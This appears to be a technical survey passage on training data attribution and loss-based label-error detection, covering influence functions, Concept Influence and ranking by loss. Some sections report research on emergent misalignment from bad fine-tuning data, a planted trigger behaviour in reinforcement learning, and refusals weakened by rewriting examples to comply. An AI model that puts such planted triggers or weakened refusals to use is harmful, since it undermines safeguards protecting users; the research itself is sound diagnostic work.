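TRAK is an influence estimate that compresses gradients by random projection. On the function task, its share dropped from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty. EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Distractors reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. Embedding similarity, measured at the last word of the text, did badly everywhere. BM25 consistently did well, but largely because the functions and rules had distinctive words that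 appeared in both the documents and the questions. The number of facts mattered less.

Part of the decline may come from correct scores. If fifty documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes little, so a low influence score for each could be correct. The benchmark counts those low scores as misses because it tests whether the method finds documents that support the fact.

Yu and colleagues did find a real weakness, however, in how the scores treat individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model predicts. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, then

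gradient of −ln *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The loss on the right is the negative log-odds. At *p* = 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. After training, the model often assigns high probability to the token that states the fact, so that token contributes almost nothing to the document's score, and averaging over the rest of the document shrinks its contribution further. In one case, the ordinary loss ranked a document that taught the relevant rule 1,499th out of 1,500, with the highest token scores on irrelevant item names. With log-odds, the scores shifted to the words that gave the outcome, and the document rose to 12th.

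The researchers tried using log-odds gradients and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For a plain dot product of gradients, with distractors and fifty documents per fact, the share of correct documents was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only top-token averaging, 0.35 with only log-odds gradients, and 1.00 with both.

The model was trained on the ordinary loss, so log-odds gradients no longer estimate what the influence function was meant to estimate, and only retraining can justify using them. Yu and colleagues therefore took an older benchmark of real facts, removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. Using log-odds raised the largest drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Using both changes raised the largest drop for EK-FAC from 30% to 46%. This is much better evidence of cause than a list of documents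 that mention the right fact, although the experiments cover only one-token answers.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods to see whether they pick the same documents. The methods come from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and ranked 1,000 documents for each combination. Gradient and embedding rankings were almost uncorrelated. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. These patterns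 were similar across models and datasets.

Plain gradient similarity and the full influence function did well on this pairwise test, even though their rankings had a negligible correlation. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one method can stand in for another despite a low correlation. But their test fits a new weight for each query, and with a negative weight it can predict a ranking perfectly from its exact reverse. Someone who swapped the two methods could then mistake the most harmful documents for the most helpful.

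The study didn't retrain any models, so it can't show which family is right, but the researchers' reading of the top documents helps explain why the families differ. BM25 often matched on prompt templates that many documents shared. Gradients and embeddings tended to group documents by the kind of response, for example putting refusals of unsafe requests next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date. The researchers also warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

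### Similarity used openly in place of influence

Some developers choose similarity because the alternatives take too much computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs built to be easy to interpret. Its pretraining text consists of about 11 billion short chunks, and a separate model computed an embedding for each. When Steerling produces an output, a small network converts its internal representation into the same format as those embeddings, and a search returns the chunks with the highest cosine similarity. The user can then look up the source documents.

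Madsen and colleagues write that computing influence at this scale is intractable, and they call their retrieval "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They tested the accuracy of the compressed index by querying it with 1,000 of its stored chunks, and it returned the same chunk in its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This test checks that the index works, but not whether the retrieved chunks affected the output.

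The retrieval is useful for finding out whether the training data contained a claim or passage like the one the model produced. But the paper lists it as "training data attribution" and introduces it with the question of which training examples are most influential. A user who sees only that label could easily mistake the retrieved chunks for causes of the output.

### What happens when someone changes the influential examples?

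A developer who finds an undesirable behaviour usually wants to fix the training data, and removing the suspected examples also tests whether they caused it. However, ordinary influence functions start from a particular output, so its incidental wording can affect which training examples they identify. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and asides about identity checks and free-speech law. The influence function highlighted training text about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

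Their alternative keeps the influence formula but replaces the output *f* with the activation of a concept,

*f*ᵥ = ⟨**v**, **a**⟩

where **a** is the model's internal activation on the query and **v** is a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". For the revenge question, this version highlighted text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on datasets of half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as poor medical advice or insecure code. Training on narrow bad data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every setting, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. With insecure code, the model trained on the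 full dataset had an "evil" score near 1%, and training on only the highest-ranked examples made the score about ten times as high.

A much faster method scores each training example by the dot product of its activation with **v**. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, it gave the best result of all the methods. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on everything, but lowered the "evil" score from about 2.3 to 0.8. However, it sometimes failed completely to find the cause when the bad data looked unlike the behaviour it produced, as when flawed solutions to maths problems made a model malicious.

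Luo and colleagues got much less encouraging results from removing examples. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four language models with between one and seven billion parameters. They used influence functions to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen abstention and the 2.5% that should most weaken it. They then deleted each set or doubled its weight, and retrained from the same starting point with the data in the same order. The effects were small and inconsistent, no better than for random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Weighting the examples differently didn't help.

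Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked far better. The model abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when they gave an answer. Both effects were much larger than those from rewriting random examples. The researchers then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the seven-billion-weight model. The table gives its scores on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.841. The "influential" examples are those that should strengthen refusal.

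| Change to the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite responses to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly strengthen refusal made the model slightly less safe, and deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting them to comply had a very large effect, while rewriting them to refuse helped a little but also made the model refuse far more harmless requests on another test.

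Luo and colleagues argue that influence functions identify good examples to intervene on, even though reweighting those examples does little. That may well be true, but rewriting the examples doesn't show that the originals caused the model's original behaviour. Rewriting replaces their content, so it shows what a model can learn from those prompts, regardless of what it learned from them before. The influence functions predicted the effect of reweighting, and that prediction failed.

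The results probably differ from Kowal's because of how concentrated the cause is. Half of each of Kowal's synthetic datasets was bad, and removing the worst of that half left less bad data to learn from. An ordinary fine-tuning set may teach abstention through thousands of examples. If so, deleting 2.5% has little effect because the remaining examples still teach it, just as deleting one of 100 copies of an example leaves 99.

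### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own answers, called rollouts, so its training data are generated during training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause to test whether attribution could find that cause. He first used brief supervised training to teach a 1.5-billion-weight model to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, for the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement steps, he gave a bonus to some rollouts containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced how often the model produced "QZXBT" by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

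The attribution methods detected which training steps involved learning, but within those steps they did no better than chance. This was partly inevitable, since Nautiyal had stored only one gradient for each step. About 40% of the rollouts the methods ranked highest had the bonus, against 9% by chance, but ranking rollouts by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behaviour, did equally well. The training algorithm compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt and learns nothing if they are all equal. The bonus made the rewards unequal, which produced larger gradients.

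He then computed a gradient for each rollout separately, using new answers from a saved version of the model, and corrected for how fluent the text was. The results were so unstable that someone who stopped after one run could have reported either success or failure. In three training runs with identical settings, the chance that a method would rank an answer with the behaviour above one without it was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. With a fresh set of answers from the second model, its figure fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

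The gradient of the trigger tokens alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. This fits Yu's finding that the useful evidence is in a few tokens and is lost in averaging. However, Nautiyal tested only one small model and one artificial trigger.

### Why a short list can mislead even when the scores are right

Nobody can read thousands of scored documents, so an explanation shows perhaps ten. In the example with 125 copies, the scores for single deletions are almost exactly right, but both obvious ways of choosing ten give unhelpful lists. The copies labelled "6" have the largest absolute scores (0.0064 against 0.0016), so a list of the ten most influential examples would contain only images labelled "6", even though the prediction is "0". A list of the ten that most support the prediction would show the same image ten times. Deleting all ten would lower the probability only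 from 0.80 to 0.78, because 90 copies labelled "0" would remain.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a way to score the whole list. Their selection relevance score measures how well the gradients of the selected examples can reproduce the gradient **g** of the query:

selection relevance = 10 log₁₀ (average ‖**g**‖² / average ‖**g** − **ĝ**‖²)

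Here **ĝ** is a weighted average of the selected gradients, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The score is in decibels, and zero means the list does no better than a gradient of all zeros, which is equivalent to showing no examples. Adding copies of a document already in the list doesn't improve the score.

The researchers fine-tuned three small language models and explained 1,000 outputs using a pool of 86,600 training documents. They ranked the documents with BM25 and with two gradient methods, DataInf and LESS. They also tried a selection rule that balances a document's rank against how well the chosen set represents the top 100. The table shows the scores for lists of ten.

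| Documents selected | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Balanced for coverage | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

For both gradient methods, the documents ranked most influential did far worse than random ones, and those ranked least influential did best. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that top-ranked documents are often outliers that affect many outputs, and that a document can make an output more likely without resembling it, for instance by providing a contrast.

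The formula may explain much of the result. Because the weights must add up to 1, the score can't shrink a gradient that is too long. A single document whose gradient points in exactly the right direction but is 15 times as long as the query's would score −22.9, about the same as the lists from DataInf. Documents with near-zero gradients score close to zero whatever they contain, which would explain the success of the lowest-ranked ones. Very long gradients also spoiled the influence functions in Hanawa's tests.

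To check the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained the models for one more step on each list and measured whether this made the original output more likely than a step on random documents did. The correlation between this effect and selection relevance was only 0.09 over all the lists, but 0.58 among lists that scored above zero. A positive score is therefore some sign that the documents support the output. Schoenegger and Roth stress that the score measures relevance, not faithfulness, and they can't tell whether the gradient methods scored badly because their influence estimates were wrong.

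A better display for the 125 copies would show the image once per label, with the number of copies and the measured effect of removing them all. The reader would then see that 100 copies support the prediction and 25 oppose it, which a list of ten separate examples could not show.

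## What does sorting examples by loss show?

Ranking examples by loss is far simpler than estimating their influence. It takes a trained model, a labelled collection and one pass through the data:

1. Run the model on every example without updating its weights, and keep each example's loss separately. Training software normally reports only the average.
2. Sort the examples from the highest loss to the lowest.
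3. Display the top of the list, showing each input with its recorded label, the predicted class and the probability the model gave that class.
4. Decide what the right answer is, preferably before looking at the prediction.
5. Write down a cause, such as a wrong label, a damaged input, an ambiguous or rare case, a fault in the software that prepares the inputs, or a plain mistake by the model.

Without the written causes, an engineer tends to remember the strangest examples instead of the most common problems.

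Rubrix's developers did roughly this with the 120,000 training items of AG News. They took a fine-tuned classifier from a public website, loaded the 500 or so items with the highest loss into their annotation tool, and relabelled the first 100 in under ten minutes. They report that all 100 labels were wrong. Seven of the ten highest-loss items were labelled "sports", including a story about 1,150 job cuts at Jaguar and one about the kidnapping of a CNN producer in Gaza.

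This is a tool maker's own demonstration, and the people who judged the labels could see the model's predictions. The sixth item is about a group of Marine wives who "are running" for the family of an officer killed in Iraq. It is labelled sports and the model predicted world news, but the story may well be about a race, which would make the label right. In a later version of the tutorial, Rubrix's developers claim only that the first 50 labels were wrong. They also found many possible errors among the next 400 items but didn't count them, so the demonstration gives no error rate for the rest of the collection.

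The confidences in a display need checking too. In Rubrix's table, the predicted class for the top item has a probability of 0.06. This is impossible with four classes, because their probabilities must add up to 1 and the largest must therefore be at least 0.25. The code normalised the scores across the items in a batch instead of across the four classes. It computed the losses separately and correctly, so the error doesn't affect the ranking.

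### Training loss and held-out loss

A high loss means different things for training examples and held-out ones. The model is trained to fit every training label, so if the loss on one is still high after training, the rest of the data probably led the model to a different answer. Training loss is therefore useful for finding labels that conflict with similar examples, while held-out loss is the better guide to failures on new inputs.

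Suppose an image of a 6 has the label "0". A network trained on the image might give "0" a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01, while a network that never saw it might give "0" a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. If examples are sorted from highest loss to lowest, the mislabelled image would be near the bottom of the list for the first network and near the top for the second.

An engineer can also get held-out losses for the training data by splitting it into, say, four parts. They train a model on three parts, score the fourth, and repeat until every example has a loss from a model that didn't train on it. This takes four more training runs, and the losses come from those four models instead of the one the engineer wants to examine.

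*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) used loss to find label errors in held-out text. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the training part of each dataset and ranked the validation or test items by loss. For two collections of reviews, they had crowd workers check the highest-loss items. The workers confirmed, for example, that a film review ending "Definitely would recommend" was wrongly labelled "negative". Ranking by loss found label errors far more precisely than earlier, more complicated methods.

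Chong and colleagues also compared 13 language models and found that a model's average loss closely predicted how many of its top-ranked items were real label errors, and that better models had more of them. This is a drawback for someone looking for the model's own failures, because faulty labels probably take up more of the top of the list as the model improves.

### Confident mistakes and hesitant ones

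Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but loss is higher when the model gives the correct class a lower probability. Suppose a network gives the correct class of one image a probability of 0.30 and a wrong class 0.35. The prediction is wrong, and the loss is 1.20. On a second image, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.001, and the loss is 6.91. Sorting by loss ranks the second mistake far above the first. Engineers often want this ranking because users get no warning when a model is confidently wrong.

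However, a few confident mistakes can hide a much larger problem. For example, a two-class model might have a loss of 7 on each of five held-out examples, a loss of 1 on each of another 500, and almost no loss on the rest.

| Examples | Probability of the recorded label | Loss each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0009 | 7 | 35 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 1 | 500 |

The model is wrong on all 505 examples, since it gives each label a probability below half. The 500 hesitant mistakes account for 93% of the total loss and 99% of the errors, but a display of the top five examples includes none of them. A display of the top twelve would include seven, in no meaningful order. If the top five are mislabelled, the engineer might correct them and conclude that the model is fine.

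The engineer can guard against this with two quick checks. The first is to calculate what share of the total loss comes from the displayed examples, which here is under 7%. The second is to look at a random sample of all the errors. In a sample of 50 from these 505, about 49 or 50 would be hesitant mistakes. If many of them have something in common, the model may have a general weakness that the sorted list would not show.

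### Faults that people have found

Some of the most useful discoveries concern how people collected the data. *Modeling the Real World with High-Density Visual Particle Dynamics* (Whitney, Varley and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after a series of movements. The data came from five robots over several months and covered about 60 tasks. The model has no classes, so its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded pixel colours.

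After training, the researchers plotted a histogram of the losses on a sample of the training data. It had a long tail, with some losses many times the average. They chose a threshold from the histogram and searched for recordings with losses above it. In one, a person was standing in the robot's workspace. In another, the calibration of the wrist camera was so far off that, when the researchers combined the two cameras' views in three dimensions, the table appeared as two intersecting planes. They also found faulty exposures and a recording in which the robot's arm blocked almost the whole overhead view.

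The team hadn't known about any of these problems, and finding them let the team fix the hardware. The faults could also have spoiled other models trained on the same recordings. But Whitney and colleagues show only a few chosen examples and don't report how many of the high-loss recordings were faulty. Some may have been good recordings of movements that are hard to predict.

When researchers change labels on purpose, they know which ones are wrong and can count how many a method finds. Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, changed some of the labels in three time-series datasets and trained a classifier on each. They then ranked the training examples by loss, by six versions of influence functions, and by representer points, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from individual training examples. The table shows the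 share of wrong labels a person would find by checking the top 10% of each ranking, when 10% of the labels were wrong. For influence functions and representer points, it gives the result for the best version.

| Dataset | Loss | Influence functions | Representer points | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial anomalies | 94% | 84% | 12% | 9% |
| Pen movements | 88% | 81% | 38% | 9% |
| Engine recordings | 71% | 46% | 9% | 11% |

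Loss did best on all three, even though the comparison used the best of six versions of influence functions, picked afterwards. It also took almost no extra computation, since training computes it anyway. Influence functions may still be better for purposes this test doesn't cover, such as tracing one particular prediction.

Ranking by loss failed to find most wrong labels when the model hadn't learned the task. With half the labels in the anomaly dataset wrong, the classifier was 17% accurate, and checking the top half of the loss ranking found 17% of the wrong labels. The two figures match because, with two classes, a prediction disagrees with a flipped label only if the prediction is correct, so a model that is rarely correct gives most flipped labels a low loss. Two of the influence rankings found 83% of the wrong labels. In the earlier test on the same dataset, with 10% of the labels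 wrong, one of these two found only 14% of them. The other found 83%, but only 41% on the pen movements and 9% on the engine recordings, so an engineer wouldn't know in advance which ranking to trust.

### Errors that the model has memorised

Randomly mislabelled examples are easiest to find by loss early in training. A large network first learns patterns that many examples share, and a wrong label conflicts with those patterns, so the mislabelled example has a high loss. If training continues, the network eventually fits the wrong label too, and the loss falls.

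Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators. They used the noisiest set, in which 40% of the labels are wrong. For each ranking they report an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. Ranking by loss gave an AUC of 0.980 after two passes through the training data. The AUC was 0.757 after forty passes, by which time the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels.

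By then, the network's predictions disagreed with the recorded labels on only 0.6% of the images checked, although 39% of those labels were wrong. A list of the training errors would have made the dataset look almost clean. The results on text were worse. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model, on news items with many wrong labels, ranking by loss had an AUC of 0.460 at the end of training, slightly worse than a random order. Rubrix's ranking worked on news items, probably because its classifier had not trained long enough to memorise the errors.

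The simplest remedy is to record the losses during training. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) describes a system that selects photographs of the back of the eye for manual review, using the whole sequence of each photograph's losses. In a test with planted label errors, correcting the labels this way raised the best accuracy from 95.93% to 96.50%. Training on the original labels, before the errors were planted, gave 96.57%, so the corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy.

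If only the final model is available, the engineer needs a different score. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends self-influence, which estimates how much the loss on a training example would fall if that example were given more weight. A manual check of the 20 examples with the highest self-influence found that 16 were mislabelled or ambiguous. But self-influence depends on the size of the example's gradient, which shrinks as the model fits the label. In Li's comparison, self-influence had an AUC of 0.747 after forty passes, no better than the loss.

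Li and colleagues instead look at which weights an example would change most (the pattern of its gradient), regardless of how large the change is. They compare this pattern with the average for each class, and flag the example if it would fit better with a different label. This gave an AUC of 0.965 on the same fitted network. On nine text tasks the average AUC was lower, at 0.723, but still above the 0.564 for loss. These results come from the developers' own tests, in a preliminary version of the paper.

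### Errors that follow a rule

If the wrong labels are consistent, the model can learn them as a pattern, and their loss may never be high. Suppose the image that appears 125 times in the training data shows a 6, but 100 of the copies are labelled "0" and 25 are labelled "6". A model that gives "0" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 0.22 on each wrong label and 1.61 on each correct one. Sorting the copies from highest loss to lowest would put the correct labels first.

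*Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes how a business can train a model on faulty records. A company trains a model on data from shopping websites to predict which customers will leave. One website changes its checkout page, and the company's software stops recording some purchases. The affected customers now look as though they have left, and the model learns that similar customers will leave too. Its predictions fit the faulty records, so those records have low loss.

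Wu and colleagues prove that in an extreme case the loss on the corrupted records falls to zero as their number grows. They consider a logistic regression model with two classes and assume that the corrupted records have no features in common with the correct ones. They also assume that all the corrupted records lie along a single direction in feature space, and that some setting of the weights fits all their wrong labels. The proof then works like this:

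1. The two groups of records share no features, so the model's weights split into two separate sets. Correct records have no effect on the weights that determine the predictions for corrupted ones.
2. Training adjusts that second set to fit the wrong labels, with nothing to contradict them.
3. Only a penalty on large weights holds the fit back. The penalty stays the same however many corrupted records there are, while the benefit of fitting them grows with their number.
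4. With enough corrupted records, larger weights are worth the penalty, and the loss on each record approaches zero.

The effect is easy to see with a single weight *w*. Let each of *K* corrupted records have a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), and let the penalty be *w*². Training minimises

*K* ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) + *w*²

With 10 corrupted records, the best *w* is 1.18 and each of them has a loss of 0.27. With 100, the loss is 0.058, and with 1,000 it is 0.009. The more corrupted records there are, the further down the list they appear. Their self-influence also falls to zero, so sorting by it instead of loss wouldn't help.

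The experiments show a similar effect, although real data rarely separate so neatly. One model decided whether two catalogue entries referred to the same publication. Wu and colleagues changed half of the "match" labels to "no match", then scored each ranking by how early the changed labels appeared, with a perfect ranking scoring about 1. Ranking by loss scored 0.35. In another experiment, they labelled every training email containing the word "deal" as spam, and ranking by loss scored only 0.02.

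Their own system, Rain, uses information from outside the training data. A user complains about a result, for example by saying that the number of matching publications should be higher, and Rain estimates which training records to remove to correct it. Its better method scored 0.99 on the publications and 0.40 on the emails. However, the user has to be right about whether the result is too high or too low, so somebody must already suspect that it is wrong.

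Held-out data don't solve this problem if they contain the same mistakes, because a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes will repeat them on held-out examples and get a low loss. Chong and colleagues tested label errors made by human annotators, which often depend on the wording of the text. As they added more of the harder kinds of error to both the training and test data, the model's accuracy on the faulty test labels appeared to rise, while its accuracy on clean labels fell. Losses on human errors also overlapped with losses on correct labels much more than losses on random errors did.

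### Training more on high-loss examples

A program that automatically trains on the top of the list can't ignore mislabelled examples the way a person reading it can. Some training methods save computation by concentrating on high-loss examples, assuming the model has already learned the rest. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested two of these methods on CIFAR-10.

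Selective Backprop is more likely to train on an example if its loss is high compared with other recent losses. In its more selective setting, it trains on about a third of the examples it considers. On the original data, this setting reached the target error with a third of the usual training work, and its lowest test error was 4.4%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary training. When Hu and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with random ones, the error was 33.7% with Selective Backprop and 13.3% with ordinary training.

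The method chose corrupted examples much more often than their share of the data. The second method did less damage, mainly because a safeguard switches off its prioritisation when it is unlikely to help. With prioritisation off, the second method saved almost no computation.

The researchers also tried choosing examples on which the model was uncertain, measured by how widely it spread its probability over the classes. This measure doesn't depend on the recorded label. With half the labels random, choosing by uncertainty reached the target error with half the usual training work. But when they replaced half the images with random noise instead, it did slightly worse than choosing by loss. So neither score reliably separates useful hard examples from useless ones.

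### Loss in language models

A language model's loss on a passage is usually the average over its tokens. A high average often means only that the text was hard to predict. If a document contains a random ten-digit reference number, the best any model can do is give each digit a probability of 0.1, which makes the expected loss 2.3 per digit, or 23 for the whole number. Rare names cause a similar problem because many names could fit in the same place, and text garbled by a faulty scan has few patterns that a model can use.

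Averaging loss over tokens makes short texts with one odd word especially prominent. A ten-token headline with one token at a loss of 12 and nine at 1 has an average of 2.1. A 500-token article with ten tokens at 12 and the rest at 1 has an average of only about 1.2. Summing the losses would favour long texts, whatever they contain. An engineer can reduce these problems by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text. Both models have a high loss on a random number, so most of that loss cancels out, leaving text on which the first model does unusually badly. Subtraction also cancels the loss on text that both models predict badly, even if a better model could have predicted it.

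Loss also measures how well the model predicts a text, not whether the text is true. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.2 after "The capital of Australia is". The loss on the last word is then 0.36 for the false sentence and 1.61 for the true one, so a ranking from highest to lowest loss would put the true sentence above the false one.

When the same model answers a question about Australia's capital, it will probably write "Sydney". There is no recorded answer to compare this with, so the failure has no loss. Computing the loss on the model's own words doesn't help, because the model normally writes words it assigns a high probability. A fluent false answer would therefore have a low loss.

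Someone has to supply a reference answer first. With "Canberra" as the reference, the loss is 1.61 and the question can be ranked. This works for answers of a word or two, but a longer answer can be correct in many wordings, and the model may give a low probability to the one in the reference. Developers can instead have a person or another model grade each answer. Grades of right or wrong don't produce a ranking, but developers can sort the wrong answers by how confident the model was. As with labels, a wrong reference or a grading mistake makes a correct answer look like a confident failure.

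## Is a high-loss example a model failure or a faulty label?

A high loss can mean that the model is wrong, that the label is wrong, or that the input has no single right answer. An engineer who treats every high-loss example as a model failure will try to fix faults the model doesn't have, and one who treats them all as bad labels will delete evidence of real faults.

### Five causes of a high loss

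The simplest cause of a high loss is a label error. SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, labels the sentence "Lacks depth" as positive. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) lists it with nine other label errors. A model that correctly classifies the sentence as negative has a high loss on it.

An ambiguous input has more than one defensible label. Larson and Leach checked a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and forms, in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). Some pages fit two categories, and many questionnaires closely resemble forms. Each page can have only one label, so a model that picks the other reasonable category gets a high loss.

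An atypical example might be a familiar object photographed from an unusual angle. The training set may contain too few similar photos for the model to learn from.

An input from outside the task has no correct label. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a dog in a collection of digits. RVL-CDIP contains a real case, a placeholder page stating that the image is not available online.

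The last cause is a real weakness of the model. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes and found signs that it relied on the background. A network like that can mistake an ordinary, correctly labelled horse for an airplane if the photo shows it against the sky.

Each cause calls for a different response:

| Cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Label error | Correct the label |
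| Ambiguous input | Accept either label, or leave the example out of the score |
| Atypical example | Keep it and collect more like it |
| Input from outside the task | Remove it |
| Real weakness | Change the training data or the model, then test again |

The causes can overlap. Horses against the sky may also be rare in the training data, which could be why the network never learned to ignore the background.

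### Why one loss value can't separate them

A faulty label and a model failure can produce the same loss. If the model gives a probability of 0.05 to the faulty label "positive" for "Lacks depth" and to the correct label "horse" for the horse against the sky, the loss is 3.0 in both cases.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, studied this question under controlled conditions. They made some images harder to learn in three ways: by including fewer images of a class, by making the images within a class more varied, and by altering images to bring them closer to the decision boundary. Separately, they replaced some labels with random ones. They applied both changes at five levels, so they knew how hard and how badly labelled each group of images was. Hardness and wrong labels affected loss and confidence in the same way, so a filter based on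 either measure would throw out difficult images along with mislabelled ones.

Forouzesh and Thiran found only one measure that rose with wrong labels but not with hardness, the distance between an image's embedding and the average embedding of all images with the same label. A difficult picture of a cat still has something in common with other cat pictures, and its embedding moves towards theirs during training, but the embedding of a dog picture labelled "cat" doesn't necessarily do so. The difference was clearest about halfway through training, when the network classified half of the training images correctly. They got their best filter by combining this distance with the share of training passes in which the network predicted the recorded label.

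Their hard examples were artificial, though, and their wrong labels were random. A real atypical example may look so unlike the rest of its class that it stays far from the average even though its label is right.

Many methods for finding difficult or mislabelled examples have had much weaker tests than this. Of the 18 that Seedat and colleagues reviewed, none had been tested quantitatively on atypical examples, and only one had been tested quantitatively on label errors that depend on the input, as when a labeller mistakes a car for a truck because the two look alike. Most tests used labels changed at random, which are easier to detect. Seedat and colleagues then ran 13 methods on eight kinds of difficulty, in more than 14,000 set-ups, and found that a method's performance varied with the kind of difficulty. A good score on random label errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will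 not flag atypical examples as mislabelled.

### Learning and forgetting

The history of an example's loss contains more information than its final value. One way to summarise it is the area under the margin, which Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, write as

area under the margin = average over training of (*p* of the recorded label − highest *p* of any other class)

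Suppose an engineer saves the network five times during training. For one image the margins are 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, which average 0.79. For another they are −0.8, −0.6, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.98, which average 0.04. The final losses are about the same, but in the first three saves the network scored another class above the second image's label.

A low average doesn't show why an example was slow to learn. When Maini and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and photographs together, it learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled ones, because photographs are harder to learn than digits.

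They therefore added a second stage, in which the network can forget:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train the network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly, including the mislabelled ones.
3. Continue training on B alone.
4. After each pass through B, check the network's predictions on A, and record when it starts getting each example permanently wrong.

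Networks forgot mislabelled examples within a few passes, forgot rare examples slowly, and kept classifying complex but well-represented examples correctly. A likely reason is that B contains many correctly labelled images similar to a mislabelled one, and training on them makes the network stop predicting the wrong label. Nothing in B contradicts the label of a rare example, so the network forgets it only gradually. B also contains other examples similar to the complex ones, which reinforce what the network learned from A.

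On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed at random, forgetting time separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures taken only during the first stage. All ten SST-2 mistakes came from the sentences that a language model forgot by the third pass.

But fast forgetting doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The horses against the sky and the airplanes against green backgrounds were also among the first examples the network forgot, and their labels were right. B contradicted these examples because most of its horses and airplanes had the usual backgrounds. In these cases fast forgetting was a sign of a weakness in the model, and only someone looking at the pictures could tell that from a wrong label.

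An engineer can also follow the loss on held-out data. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, saved a model after every pass through a set of training videos, then averaged the loss of each frame in other videos over all the saved versions. They tested this on recordings of gallbladder operations, with each frame labelled by surgical phase. Averaging worked much better than the final model's loss alone. The AUC was 0.920 for segments the researchers had labelled with the wrong phase, and 0.785 where they had swapped two phases. Networks that processed one frame at a time did little better than chance on the swapped phases, because each frame looked plausible on its own. So a model can reveal only the label errors that conflict with something it can represent. Alwis and colleagues also warn that ambiguous frames, rare phases and unusual but genuine operations can raise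 the average loss.

### Agreement among models

If several models contradict a label, the high loss is less likely to come from a weakness peculiar to one model. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), Hao, Lu and colleagues flag a label only if two models both predict something else with high confidence. They applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and checked many of the flagged photographs by hand. They report that it found more errors, with fewer false alarms, than earlier methods.

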